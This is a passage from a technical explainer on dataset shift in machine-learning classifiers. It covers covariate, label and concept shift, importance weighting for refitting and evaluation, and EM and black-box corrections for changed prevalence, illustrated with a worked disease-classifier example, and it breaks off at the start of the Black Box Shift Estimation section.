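# Adapting to dataset shift without the training data or retraining, and what black-box auditors can still do

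## Kinds of dataset shift and the access each remedy needs

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. For example, a model that predicts disease from patient records learns patterns from the hospitals that supplied those records. Another hospital has different patients, equipment and record-keeping habits, so the model may make more mistakes there than its developer measured, and nothing in the software indicates that the data has changed.

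The obvious remedy is to collect records from the new hospital and retrain the model, but the person who has to respond often cannot do that. A hospital that buys a classifier may receive neither the training records nor the weights (the numbers in the model that are adjusted during training). An auditor (someone who assesses a model but did not build it and cannot change it) may be allowed only to send inputs and read outputs. Their options depend on the kind of shift and on what data and model access they have.

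Suppose a company sells hospitals a disease classifier that flags 80% of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not (its false-positive rate). The company built it on a population in which 10% of patients are ill (the prevalence). Among 1,000 such patients, the classifier misses 20 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who are healthy, which makes 110 mistakes, an error rate of 11%. A classifier that flagged nobody would have an error rate of only 10% but would miss every ill patient, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to whether a medical tool is worth having.

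### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write $x$ for the input (the patient's record) and $y$ for the label (ill or healthy). The source distribution $p_s$ is the population on which the company built the model, and the target distribution $p_t$ is the one it now serves. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives the frequency of every combination of record and outcome, and it factors in two directions:

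$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

The middle expression starts from how common each record is, then gives the chance that a patient with that record is ill. The right-hand expression starts from how common the disease is, then describes what the records of ill and healthy patients look like.

Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, the buying hospital may have older patients, but a patient with a given record is as likely to be ill as before. Suppose the classifier errs on 16% of older patients and 6% of younger ones. If only the age mix differs, the error is 11% with equal numbers of each and 14% with 80% older patients. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, builds artificial covariate shifts by picking a random point among the records and selecting cases by their distance from it. This selection depends only on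 the features, so $p(y \mid x)$ does not change.

Label shift is a change in $p(y)$ with $p(x \mid y)$ fixed. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, give the case of pneumonia diagnosis during seasonal outbreaks. Let an outbreak raise the prevalence in the example from 10% to 30%. Ill patients still look the way ill patients did, so the sensitivity and the false-positive rate hold, and at prevalence $\pi$ the error is

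$$0.2\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.1 + 0.1\,\pi$$

which comes to 13%. The meaning of a flag changes much more than the error does. At the source 47% of flagged patients are ill, and during the outbreak 77% are.

Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. For example, suppose many people in a town smoke, but patient records have no field for smoking. A patient from this town then has a different chance of being ill than a patient from the source population with an identical record. If the records as a whole look the same as before, the classifier still flags 17% of patients, as it did at the source. More of the remaining 83% are now ill, but this can be found only from their outcomes. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt exclude concept shift from their study of detectors because detecting it requires target labels, the true outcomes of cases from the target distribution.

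The three kinds overlap. Label shift normally changes $p(y \mid x)$ too, as the jump from 47% to 77% shows, so anyone who sorts shifts into only covariate and concept shift will count much label shift as concept shift. *TAFFY* also defines conditional shift, which is outside the three kinds. The classes keep their proportions but the records within each class change, for example when a new scanner alters every image. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, say that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of covariate, label and concept shift.

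The question of which kind of shift occurred sometimes has no answer. If the source hospitals treated only adults and the buyer treats children, the source data contain no information about the chance of illness given a child's record, so the two populations' chances can't be compared. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves that the usual measure of concept shift, an average difference between the two conditional probabilities, can then take any value. The paper's replacement measure uses optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement, to pair source records with nearby target records, then compares the labels within each pair. This measure is always defined, but it depends on how the distance between records is measured, and estimating it requires labelled data from both populations.

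### How common each kind is

To say how much of a drop in accuracy comes from each kind of shift, one needs a way to divide the drop. The most used one here comes from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky. Let $\ell_s(x)$ be the model's expected loss on a record $x$ when the source relation between record and label holds, and $\ell_t(x)$ the same under the target relation. The two can only be compared on records that occur in both populations, so the method builds a shared distribution $m$, proportional to $p_s(x)\,p_t(x) / (p_s(x)+p_t(x))$, which is large only where both are. The total change in loss then splits into three terms:

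$$\big(E_m[\ell_s] - E_{p_s}[\ell_s]\big) + \big(E_m[\ell_t] - E_m[\ell_s]\big) + \big(E_{p_t}[\ell_t] - E_m[\ell_t]\big)$$

The middle term is the concept part because only the relation changes in it, and the outer terms together are the covariate part because only the records change. To estimate them, one trains a second classifier to tell source records from target records and gives the most weight to records it cannot confidently assign to either group.

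Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* matches each term to a different remedy. If the loss is in the first term, the remedy is to reweight the existing data. If the middle term dominates, reweighting will not repair the model, and someone has to collect new data or record new features. The last term covers cases that were nearly absent from the source data, and the remedy is to collect and label such cases.

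Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this split to five tabular datasets of census, taxi and traffic-accident records, mostly by moving a model from one state or city to another. They looked at 169 source–target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Concept shift accounted for most of the fall in 80% of these pairs according to the introduction, and in 87.2% according to the results section. Liu and colleagues also describe the 169 as all the possible pairs in seven settings, so it is unclear how often a move caused a fall that large. An income classifier moved from California to Puerto Rico lost 10.3 points, 89% of it through concept shift. A taxi model moved from New York to Bogotá lost 16.1 points, all through concept shift. Among the natural shifts, covariate shift was prominent only over time.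 A model of public insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, 13% of it through concept shift.

They attribute this to missing variables, meaning factors that affect the outcome and differ between places but have no column in the table. The Puerto Rico case supports this, since adding a variable on language cut the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. Whether a change counts as concept shift therefore depends partly on which columns the table has. In the hospital example, recording smoking may turn the same change of town into a covariate shift. Images differ because people usually assign the label by looking at the picture, so the input already contains most of what determines the label. Liu and colleagues expect strong concept shift in images only when the labelling is noisy.

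Gardner and colleagues reached a different result on 15 tabular tasks, several of them medical. Their strongest baseline's accuracy fell 5.9 points at predicting the readmission of diabetic patients when the route of admission changed, and 6.3 points at predicting deaths in intensive care when the type of insurance changed. Over all tasks and models, the loss of accuracy correlated with the change in class frequencies (about 0.7) and had no clear relation to their measures of covariate or concept shift. The correlation probably depends heavily on a few tasks, because the four with the largest label shift also have the four largest losses. The benchmark also includes only tasks on which good models lose or gain accuracy, so it cannot show how often shift is harmless.

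The two results conflict less than they seem to. The split that Liu and colleagues use has no category for label shift, so part of what they count as concept shift may be changes in class frequencies. Neither study shows how large that part is. A smaller comparison, *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), tested a pretrained model and an ensemble of decision trees on nine datasets from the two benchmarks. Both models were less accurate under concept shift than under covariate shift, but the two groups of datasets contain different prediction tasks, and some of the difference may arise because the concept-shift tasks are harder. The evidence is still strong enough that a hospital with a tabular model from elsewhere should not assume a stable $p(y \mid x)$ without checking, which requires outcomes from its own patients.

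### Six resources

Outcomes are one of six things that a method for dealing with shift may need.

| Resource | What its holder has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The records on which the developer fitted the model | Fitting the model again with different emphasis; training additional components |
| Reference set | Labelled records from a known population, outside the training data, on which the model can be run | Measuring how the model behaves on that population |
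| Weights | The model's internal numbers, and with them its gradients | Adjusting the model from within |
| Ability to retrain | The permission, staff and computing power to replace the model | Putting a new version into use |
| Output probabilities | A score such as 0.62 instead of a bare "ill" | Moving the decision threshold; correcting the score |
| Target labels | True outcomes for cases from the target distribution | Measuring the error directly; finding concept shift |

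Unlabelled target inputs are missing from the table because a hospital that runs the model has them anyway. An outside auditor may not.

It is possible to have some of these resources without the others. For example, someone can download a model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on, and a hospital can have thousands of outcomes for a model whose internals it will never see.

Papers often call for "source data" without saying whether they mean training data or a reference set, and the difference can decide whether a customer can use a method. A reference set is enough for any method that depends only on how the finished model behaves. In the example, a customer who knows that the classifier flags 17% of reference patients can notice the outbreak, because the classifier flags 31% at 30% prevalence. A reference set is also better than training data for such purposes, because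 models usually do better on records they were fitted to, so error rates from training data come out too low. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky measured all performance on held-out records for that reason. The reference population can also be different from the developer's. A hospital that knows how the classifier behaves on patients from some third hospital can use that to draw conclusions about its own patients, as long as the assumption that links the two populations holds.

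A reference set cannot replace training data when the method has to fit something large. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 ill patients, or about 2,500 patients in total at 10% prevalence. By contrast, the income classifier that Liu and colleagues took from California to Puerto Rico had 20,000 training records, and it is a small model by current standards. Some methods also need training data with a particular structure. The domain-generalisation methods that Gardner and colleagues tested, which try to prepare a model for populations not in its training data, require records from at least two known subpopulations, with each record marked by subpopulation.

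### What "black-box" can mean

The label "black-box" is applied to many methods but is a poor guide to which of the six resources they need. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model behind an API, where a user sends an input and gets back probabilities but doesn't know the architecture, weights or training data. The paper contrasts this with white-box access, where the weights and gradients are open, and grey-box access, where a user can read some internal signals, such as features, but not the whole model.

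In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) use "black box" in a weaker sense, for a classifier whose outputs are all the method uses. They had trained the classifier themselves and had held-out source data to compare with the target. They tried both the full probabilities and the decisions alone, which matters to a hospital whose software shows only "flag" or "no flag". When Liu and colleagues write that the classifier separating source from target can be any black-box method, they mean that any learning algorithm will work, which has nothing to do with access.

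Even in its strict sense, the label "black-box" describes the access a method needs to the model but not the data it needs. Zhang and colleagues' list of black-box methods includes one that cleans each target image with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise step by step. This method needs no access to the classifier's internals, but someone must first train the generator on source data, which an API customer does not have.

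### Improving, measuring and detecting

Work on dataset shift has three aims that papers often treat together: improving the predictions, estimating how good they are, and detecting that the population has changed. Achieving one can do nothing for the others. If the prevalence in the example falls from 10% to 5%, the share of flagged patients drops from 17% to 13.5%. With enough patients, a statistical test will detect that change, even though the error has fallen from 11% to 10.5%. In the smoking town, the same test detects no change, but the classifier misses more ill people. Rabanser and colleagues separate detecting a shift from judging its harm, and note that populations shift constantly and often harmlessly. They also point out that nobody can compute the target error directly without labels. Their heuristic for judging harm is to have someone label the cases that look least like the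 source and check the model on those.

A customer can act on all three without access to the model's weights. The hospital can move the threshold if it receives probabilities, or correct the classifier's output before the doctor sees it. It can follow up patients and count the errors. If an alarm goes off, it can send doubtful cases to a physician or stop using the product. But the hospital can't determine from unlabelled records alone which kind of shift set off the alarm, and the right correction depends on that.

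An auditor doesn't treat patients or set the classifier's threshold, so it can do little to improve predictions except recommend a correction for the developer or hospital to make. It is better placed to measure performance. With query access and labelled cases from the population in question, an auditor can run the classifier and report its sensitivity and false-positive rate for that population. Detecting change is harder from outside because it requires seeing inputs or outputs over time, and those data belong to the hospital or vendor. Whether query access is enough for a sound audit is disputed.

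## Reweighting labelled data to match a new population (from 2000)

A hospital with labelled records from one population can sometimes estimate a classifier's error rate on another without collecting new outcomes. If the populations differ only in how common each kind of patient is, which is called covariate shift, the hospital can give more weight to patients who are too rare in its records and less to those who are too common. Statisticians have used such weights since the 1950s to estimate averages for one population from a sample of another. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used them to fit a model under covariate shift, and later work on the subject builds on that paper.

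Let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the loss of a classifier $f$ on a record $x$ with outcome $y$, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The target risk is the average loss over the target distribution:

$$R_t(f) = \sum_{x,y} p_t(x)\,p_t(y \mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

Under covariate shift $p_t(y \mid x)$ equals $p_s(y \mid x)$, so one can replace the former with the latter. Multiplying and dividing by $p_s(x)$ then gives

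$$R_t(f) = \sum_{x,y} p_s(x)\,p_s(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y) = E_{p_s}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

where $w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ is the importance weight. The target risk is therefore a weighted average over source records, and only the source records need labels.

Besides covariate shift, the derivation requires overlapping support, meaning that every kind of record that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. Otherwise, the ratio's denominator would be zero for some target records.

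### A worked example

Take a new set of figures for the disease classifier. A hospital has 1,000 labelled reference patients, of whom 800 are young and 200 are old. The classifier errs on 8% of the young and 23% of the old, which makes 64 + 46 = 110 mistakes, or 11%. In the target population 40% of patients are young and 60% are old. Each young reference patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each old one a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimated target error is

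$$\frac{0.5 \times 64 + 3 \times 46}{1000} = 17\%$$

Weighting costs precision because the result now depends mostly on 200 old patients. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.25 + 200 \times 9} = 500$$

The estimate is about as precise as one from 500 unweighted patients, with a standard error of roughly 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the original 11%. The formula is only a rule of thumb, since it uses the weights but doesn't account for where the errors are. A direct calculation from the two age groups gives a standard error of 1.8 points.

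Precision gets much worse when there is little overlap. If only 20 of the 1,000 reference patients are old, each gets a weight of 30 and the effective sample size falls to about 55. Practitioners often cap large weights to avoid this. A cap of 5 raises the effective sample size to about 377, but the estimate (after dividing by the total weight) is 11% when the true error is 17%. A high effective sample size is also no evidence that the supports overlap. If the reference set has no old patients at all, every patient gets the same weight, so the effective sample size is 1,000 and the estimate is 8%, however badly the classifier does on old patients.

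The assumption of covariate shift can also fail without any sign in the unlabelled data. The outbreak, for example, was a label shift. Suppose an auditor weights on the classifier's flags alone. At the source, the classifier is wrong about 53% of flagged patients and 2.4% of unflagged ones. The share of flagged patients rises from 17% to 31%, so the weighted estimate of the error is 18%. The true error is 13%, which the auditor would get by weighting on the classes (a method that belongs with the correction of outputs under label shift). In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) construct a case in which the same labelled source data and unlabelled target data fit both kinds of shift, with a different error under each. Any method that gets one right must get the other wrong, so the auditor has to choose between them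 using outside knowledge, such as news of an outbreak.

### Estimating the ratio

With only two age groups, one can count patients and divide. Real records have many fields and few exact duplicates, so one has to estimate the ratio. The naive approach is to estimate $p_t(x)$ and $p_s(x)$ separately, then divide. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* notes that this tends to perform poorly because densities are hard to estimate. Dividing adds to the problem because a small error in a small $p_s(x)$ becomes a large error in the weight. The three common methods avoid estimating the densities.

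One can use the kind of classifier that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky trained to tell source records from target records. If $d(x)$ is its stated probability that $x$ comes from the target, and it was trained on $n_s$ source and $n_t$ target records, Bayes' rule gives

$$w(x) = \frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}$$

With 1,000 records from each population in the example, 400 of the 1,200 young patients and 600 of the 800 old ones come from the target. The odds that a record comes from the target are therefore 0.5 for young patients and 3 for old ones, the same as the weights above. The classifier must be well calibrated because the formula uses its probabilities. If $d(x)$ is close to 1 for many target records, the source and target supports may barely overlap.

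Kernel mean matching chooses weights that bring the averages of the source sample close to those of the target sample. In the example, matching the share of old patients is enough to recover the weights 0.5 and 3. For more detailed records, the method uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two records are, to match a very large collection of averages without listing them. The user has to choose the kernel. The method produces weights only for the records it is given, so the weights have to be computed again when new source records are added.

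Direct ratio fitting treats $w(x)$ as an unknown function and fits it. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* builds the function from smooth bumps centred on target inputs. It sets their heights to maximise the average of $\log w(x)$ over the target inputs while keeping the average of $w(x)$ over the source inputs at 1. To choose the width of the bumps, one can hold back some target inputs and see which width does best on them.

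All three methods need inputs from both populations, but they need neither labels nor access to the model. The source inputs must come from the records that will be weighted, which are the training data when refitting the model and the reference set when evaluating it.

### Refitting the model

Shimodaira reweighted the labelled data to refit the model. Refitting requires the training data, unlabelled target inputs and the ability to retrain, so developers can use this method but their customers rarely can.

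The weights can help only when the model cannot express the true relation between record and outcome. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, must miss somewhere, and the weights determine where. If the model can express the true relation, no weights are needed. Tian (2024) derives this result, which goes back to Shimodaira, in *Lecture 3*. For every record $x$, the true parameters have the lowest expected loss, because the excess loss of any others is a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another), which is never negative. The true parameters therefore remain best however common each record is, and weighting only makes the fit less precise.

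Large neural networks raise a different problem, since they can often classify every training record correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, suspected that weights would then stop mattering, because the network no longer has to trade errors on some records against errors on others. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the effect had disappeared for most weightings. For the average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed slightly less (78%), but the 82% figure uses a majority vote over nine runs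 for each weighting, which raises agreement.

They found the same pattern in BERT, a pretrained language model, when they trained it to recognise paraphrases. Practitioners usually train BERT on a new task for three or four epochs, but the heavily weighted versions took more than 100 to settle. In ordinary use, then, weighting has an effect whose size depends on when training stops. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) also preserved part of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The strength of an L2 penalty has nothing to do with how the population changed, so the resulting effect may not be the correct adjustment for a particular population. Removing images of one class from the training set did change the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not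 undo the change.

These experiments weighted whole classes, but the explanation applies to covariate-shift weights too. Let $m$ be a record's margin, meaning how far it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. For records with large margins, the standard classification loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$. Once the network classifies everything correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters. The margins then grow without limit, and a fixed reduction of 5.5 stops mattering. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear model on separable data converges in direction to the same boundary for any bounded positive weights. The gap shrinks extremely slowly, like $1/\log t$ after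 $t$ steps, and the weights affect its size along the way. On the part of the data that a linear model cannot separate, the weights have a lasting effect.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weak effect of weighting to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replace the loss's exponential tail with a polynomial one such as $1/m$, where $m$ is the margin. A weight of 256 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, which matters however large the margin becomes. They trained networks past the point of fitting every record, on cat and dog images with ten cats per dog and on photographs of faces. Weighting had little effect with the standard loss but improved accuracy with the polynomial loss, by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss.

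The drawback of this remedy is that the best weights are no longer the importance weights. In the setting for which Wang and colleagues prove their main result, the best weight for a class imbalance of 10 to 1 is about 1,000 instead of 10. In their experiments, they raised the weights to the power 1.5 or 2, the largest exponent that kept training stable. Stopping early also improved results with both losses, and discarding surplus records was a strong competitor.

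Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why re-weighting helps early in training in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without re-weighting, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With re-weighting, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, distinctions with more examples take less time to learn, and suitable weights equalise these times. The end state is the same with or without re-weighting.

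*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) considers retraining only a network's last layer, where weights still have a role. The last layer has too few adjustable parameters to fit every record, so the weights affect which records it fits best. A developer who refits a whole network has to stop training early, penalise large parameters or discard surplus records, and should check on held-out records that the weights made a difference.

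### Reweighting an evaluation

None of this affects the use of weights in evaluation. The identity holds for any fixed classifier, including a deep network whose training was unaffected by importance weights. The evaluator needs a reference set, unlabelled target inputs and the model's outputs on the reference records. Decisions alone, without scores, are enough to estimate an error rate. An auditor with query access can do this if they know what population the model serves, but outside auditors often do not.

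Garg and colleagues tested a simple version on image and text classifiers, weighting the reference records by the model's confidence (its highest class probability) instead of by the whole input. The estimated accuracy was off by an average of 2.3 percentage points on Amazon product reviews and 6.5 points on new versions of the ImageNet photo collection. The errors were far larger when the target contained new subtypes of the known classes, averaging 27 points in a task with 17 classes of living things, compared with 11 points when the subtypes were the same as in the source. New subtypes violate overlapping support, but weighting on confidence hides this because an unfamiliar animal can receive the same confidence score as a familiar one. The method also assumes that a given confidence implies the same chance of error in both populations.

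Clinical researchers use weights to interpret external validation, which means testing a model at a hospital that did not contribute to its development. If the model does worse there, it may be flawed, or the hospital's patients may be different. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations by weighting the new hospital's labelled records so that its patients resemble the development population, which serves as the target.

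Azizmalayeri and colleagues used 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals who had received a new heart valve through a catheter. They built a model of death within 30 days on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, for each hospital in turn. In four cases the model did worse at the outside hospital than on held-out patients from the development hospitals. Weighting shrank or removed the gap in three of these cases, which suggests that the patient mix had caused it. At Hospital 5 a clear gap remained. Its mortality was 2.7%, or 2.8% after weighting, against 3.4% at the other hospitals, and they suggest that $p(y \mid x)$ may differ there. But 2.7% of 1,672 patients is only about 45 deaths, and chance could easily produce a difference of 0.6 points in mortality.

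Their method also avoids the need to pool patient records. The usual approach trains a classifier to separate development patients from external ones, so someone must bring both sets of records together for every new hospital. Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead use the development records to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it, and that reconstructs unfamiliar records badly. The developer can train it once and share it in place of the patient data. However, a reconstruction error is not a probability density. The weight is a ratio of two similarity scores, one for each population, and is not guaranteed to equal the ratio in the identity.

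Weighting to the development population also gives little information about the patients who resemble it least. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore reported the error separately for patients similar and dissimilar to the development data, and found it markedly higher among the dissimilar patients at all five hospitals. For a buyer that will treat such patients, this breakdown is more useful than the weighted average.

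### When the data pipeline also changes

So far the records have described the patients accurately, but a software fault can change the records while the people stay the same. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If subscribers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them cancel. If the software fails to match subscribers to their listening history, it records zeros, but nobody is more likely to cancel. Importance weighting treats both as a change of population. After the fault, it gives large weights to reference subscribers who really had stopped listening, so it estimates performance for the wrong people.

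Leest and colleagues simulated both changes and calculated the error of three estimates of the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Optimal transport here matches each new record to a labelled reference record and copies its label, which assumes that records changed but outcomes did not.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
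|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening history fails to load | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was nearly exact when only the population had changed, but in the other two cases it was worse than assuming no shift.

Their remedy is to reproduce the fault on the reference set. Suppose the operator finds in the software's logs that the listening history failed to load for half of the new records. The operator sets the same fields to zero in a random half of the reference records and runs the model on the altered records. The operator then weights them using only fields that the fault did not affect, and compares the predictions with the known labels. This requires a reference set, unlabelled target inputs, the ability to run the model on altered records, and logs of what the software did to the data, but no training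 data or access to the model's internals. A hospital or vendor may have such logs, but an outside auditor would have to ask for them.

They tested the method on the 12 public datasets of the TableShift benchmark and on three prediction tasks over time. When fields went missing on TableShift, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.4 points assuming no change, 2.6 with weighting alone and 1.7 with the combined method. In the subscriber task, when the activity data was one or two weeks out of date, the error in estimated F1 was 11 points assuming no change, 17 with weighting alone and 8.5 with the combined method. For a loan-default model with missing fields, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1 than the combined method.

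The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would improve the model's performance, by comparing results on the reference set with and without a particular fault. In a simulated 12-week run of the subscriber model, a failed link to user profiles affected many records in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little. In week 9, correcting the currency units in the payment data was the most valuable repair. Without population weights, this repair wrongly appeared slightly harmful.

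These results come from favourable conditions, because Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method a list of which ones were present. When they introduced four faults at once and left some off the list, the estimates became less accurate as more were left off. The method also assumes a form of covariate shift in which the relation between the fields used for weighting and everything else stays the same. In week 8 of the subscriber run, the share of people cancelling nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply. The method missed this fall, which would have happened even without the simulated faults.

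## Correcting a fixed classifier's outputs (from 2002)

The weights in the previous section applied to labelled records, so improving predictions with them meant refitting the model. Under label shift, where the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before, a hospital can keep the model unchanged and correct the probabilities it returns. If the hospital knows how common the disease now is, the correction takes one line of arithmetic. Estimating the disease's current frequency from unlabelled patients is harder.

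### Correcting a score for a known prevalence

Suppose the disease classifier gives a patient a score of 0.40, meaning that 40% of source patients with such a record are ill. Write $\pi$ for the source prevalence and $q$ for the target prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the patient's odds of illness at the source are

$$\frac{p_s(\text{ill} \mid x)}{p_s(\text{healthy} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{ill})}{p(x \mid \text{healthy})} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

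Label shift leaves the fraction $p(x \mid \text{ill})/p(x \mid \text{healthy})$ unchanged, so the hospital only has to replace the old prior odds with the new ones:

$$\text{target odds} = \text{source odds} \times \frac{q/(1-q)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

When prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, the multiplier is 3.86. A score of 0.40 has odds of 0.67, which become 2.57, so the corrected score is 0.72. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same adjustment for medical classifiers. With more than two classes, each class gets a weight $w_y = p_t(y)/p_s(y)$, and

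$$p_t(y \mid x) = \frac{w_y\,p_s(y \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_s(j \mid x)}$$

In the example the weights are 3 for ill and 0.78 for healthy, which again turns 0.40 into 0.72.

The correction needs calibrated probabilities, the target prevalence and the class frequencies in the training data. Those frequencies can be very different from those in the developer's hospitals. For example, medical researchers often collect equal numbers of ill and healthy people. If the developer had trained the classifier on such a sample, $\pi$ would be 50%, and the same score of 0.40 would become 0.22 instead of 0.72. A customer has to ask the developer for $\pi$.

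### Estimating the prevalence by expectation–maximisation

During an outbreak, nobody may know the current prevalence. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate it from the classifier's scores on unlabelled cases. Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* that the problem came from remote sensing, where they had to classify image pixels by land cover. The shares of forest and city differ between images, so no single set of class frequencies fits them all.

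Their method is an instance of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the labels. It works as follows:

1. Set $q$ to the source prevalence.
2. Correct every target patient's score for the current $q$, using the formula above.
3. Average the corrected scores and take the average as the new $q$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $q$ stops changing.

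For simplicity, suppose the software gives only two scores, 0.47 to flagged patients and 0.024 to the rest, which are the true shares of ill patients in the two groups at the source. During the outbreak it flags 31% of patients, so the average score is $0.31 \times 0.47 + 0.69 \times 0.024 = 16\%$. This is too low because the scores are still based on a prevalence of 10%. Correcting them for a prevalence of 16% and averaging again gives 22%, and further rounds give 25%, 28% and 29%, approaching the true 30%.

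Each round makes the target data more probable under the estimated prevalence. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure could get stuck at an inferior solution. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) later proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so it has no lower peaks where the procedure could get stuck.

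Saerens and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on equal numbers from two classes, then applied them to patients of whom only 20% belonged to one class. The correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. Correcting with the true class frequencies would have given 78.3%, 79.1% and 92.6%. They produced the shift by leaving out cases of one class, which guaranteed that it was label shift. Shifts in real hospitals may be of other kinds. On artificial data whose class frequencies had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9%. They therefore recommend correcting the scores only if a likelihood-ratio test shows a significant change in the frequencies.

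### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

EM treats the scores as true probabilities, but the scores of modern neural networks often are not. Suppose the software shows 0.60 and 0.05 instead of 0.47 and 0.024, and there is no outbreak, so it flags the usual 17%. EM then converges to a prevalence of 26%, when the true prevalence is 10%. The scores average 14% at the source, so the first round raises $q$ above 10%. Each later round starts from a higher $q$ and raises the scores again.

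Alexandari and colleagues remove this error by setting the source prevalence in the formula to the average score on held-out source records (14%) instead of the share of those patients who are ill (10%). They prove that, with enough data and no shift, this is the only choice for which EM's final prevalence estimate equals its starting one. In the example, EM then leaves the scores unchanged, although they are still wrong.

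Alexandari and colleagues also calibrate the scores before running EM. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number chosen on held-out labelled records. This adjusts the network's overall confidence but often leaves some classes with scores that are too high on average, so they also add a constant for each class. They tested the combination on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a strong artificial label shift and 8,000 held-out images. The mean squared error of the estimated class weights was 0.0080 without calibration, 0.0069 with temperature scaling and 0.0002 with the class constants added. In a test on photographs of the retina, they changed the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%. With 1,000 labelled images for calibration, EM raised accuracy by 2.0 points on uncalibrated scores and by 4.65 points on scores calibrated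 with the class constants.

EM can still help when a classifier's probabilities are imperfectly calibrated. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports a simulation in which the probabilities were deliberately distorted. The estimated prevalence got worse as the distortion grew, most of all for underconfident scores, but stayed far closer to the truth than with no correction. The paper also points out that EM cannot recover the right class if the model gives it a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by any weight still gives zero.

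### Black Box Shift Estimation

If the scores are badly calibrated, or if the software shows only "flag" or "no flag", one can work from error rates instead. In the example the classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and label shift preserves both rates. If it flags 31% of target patients, then

$$0.8\,q + 0.1\,(1-q) = 0.31 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{0.31 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 30\%$$

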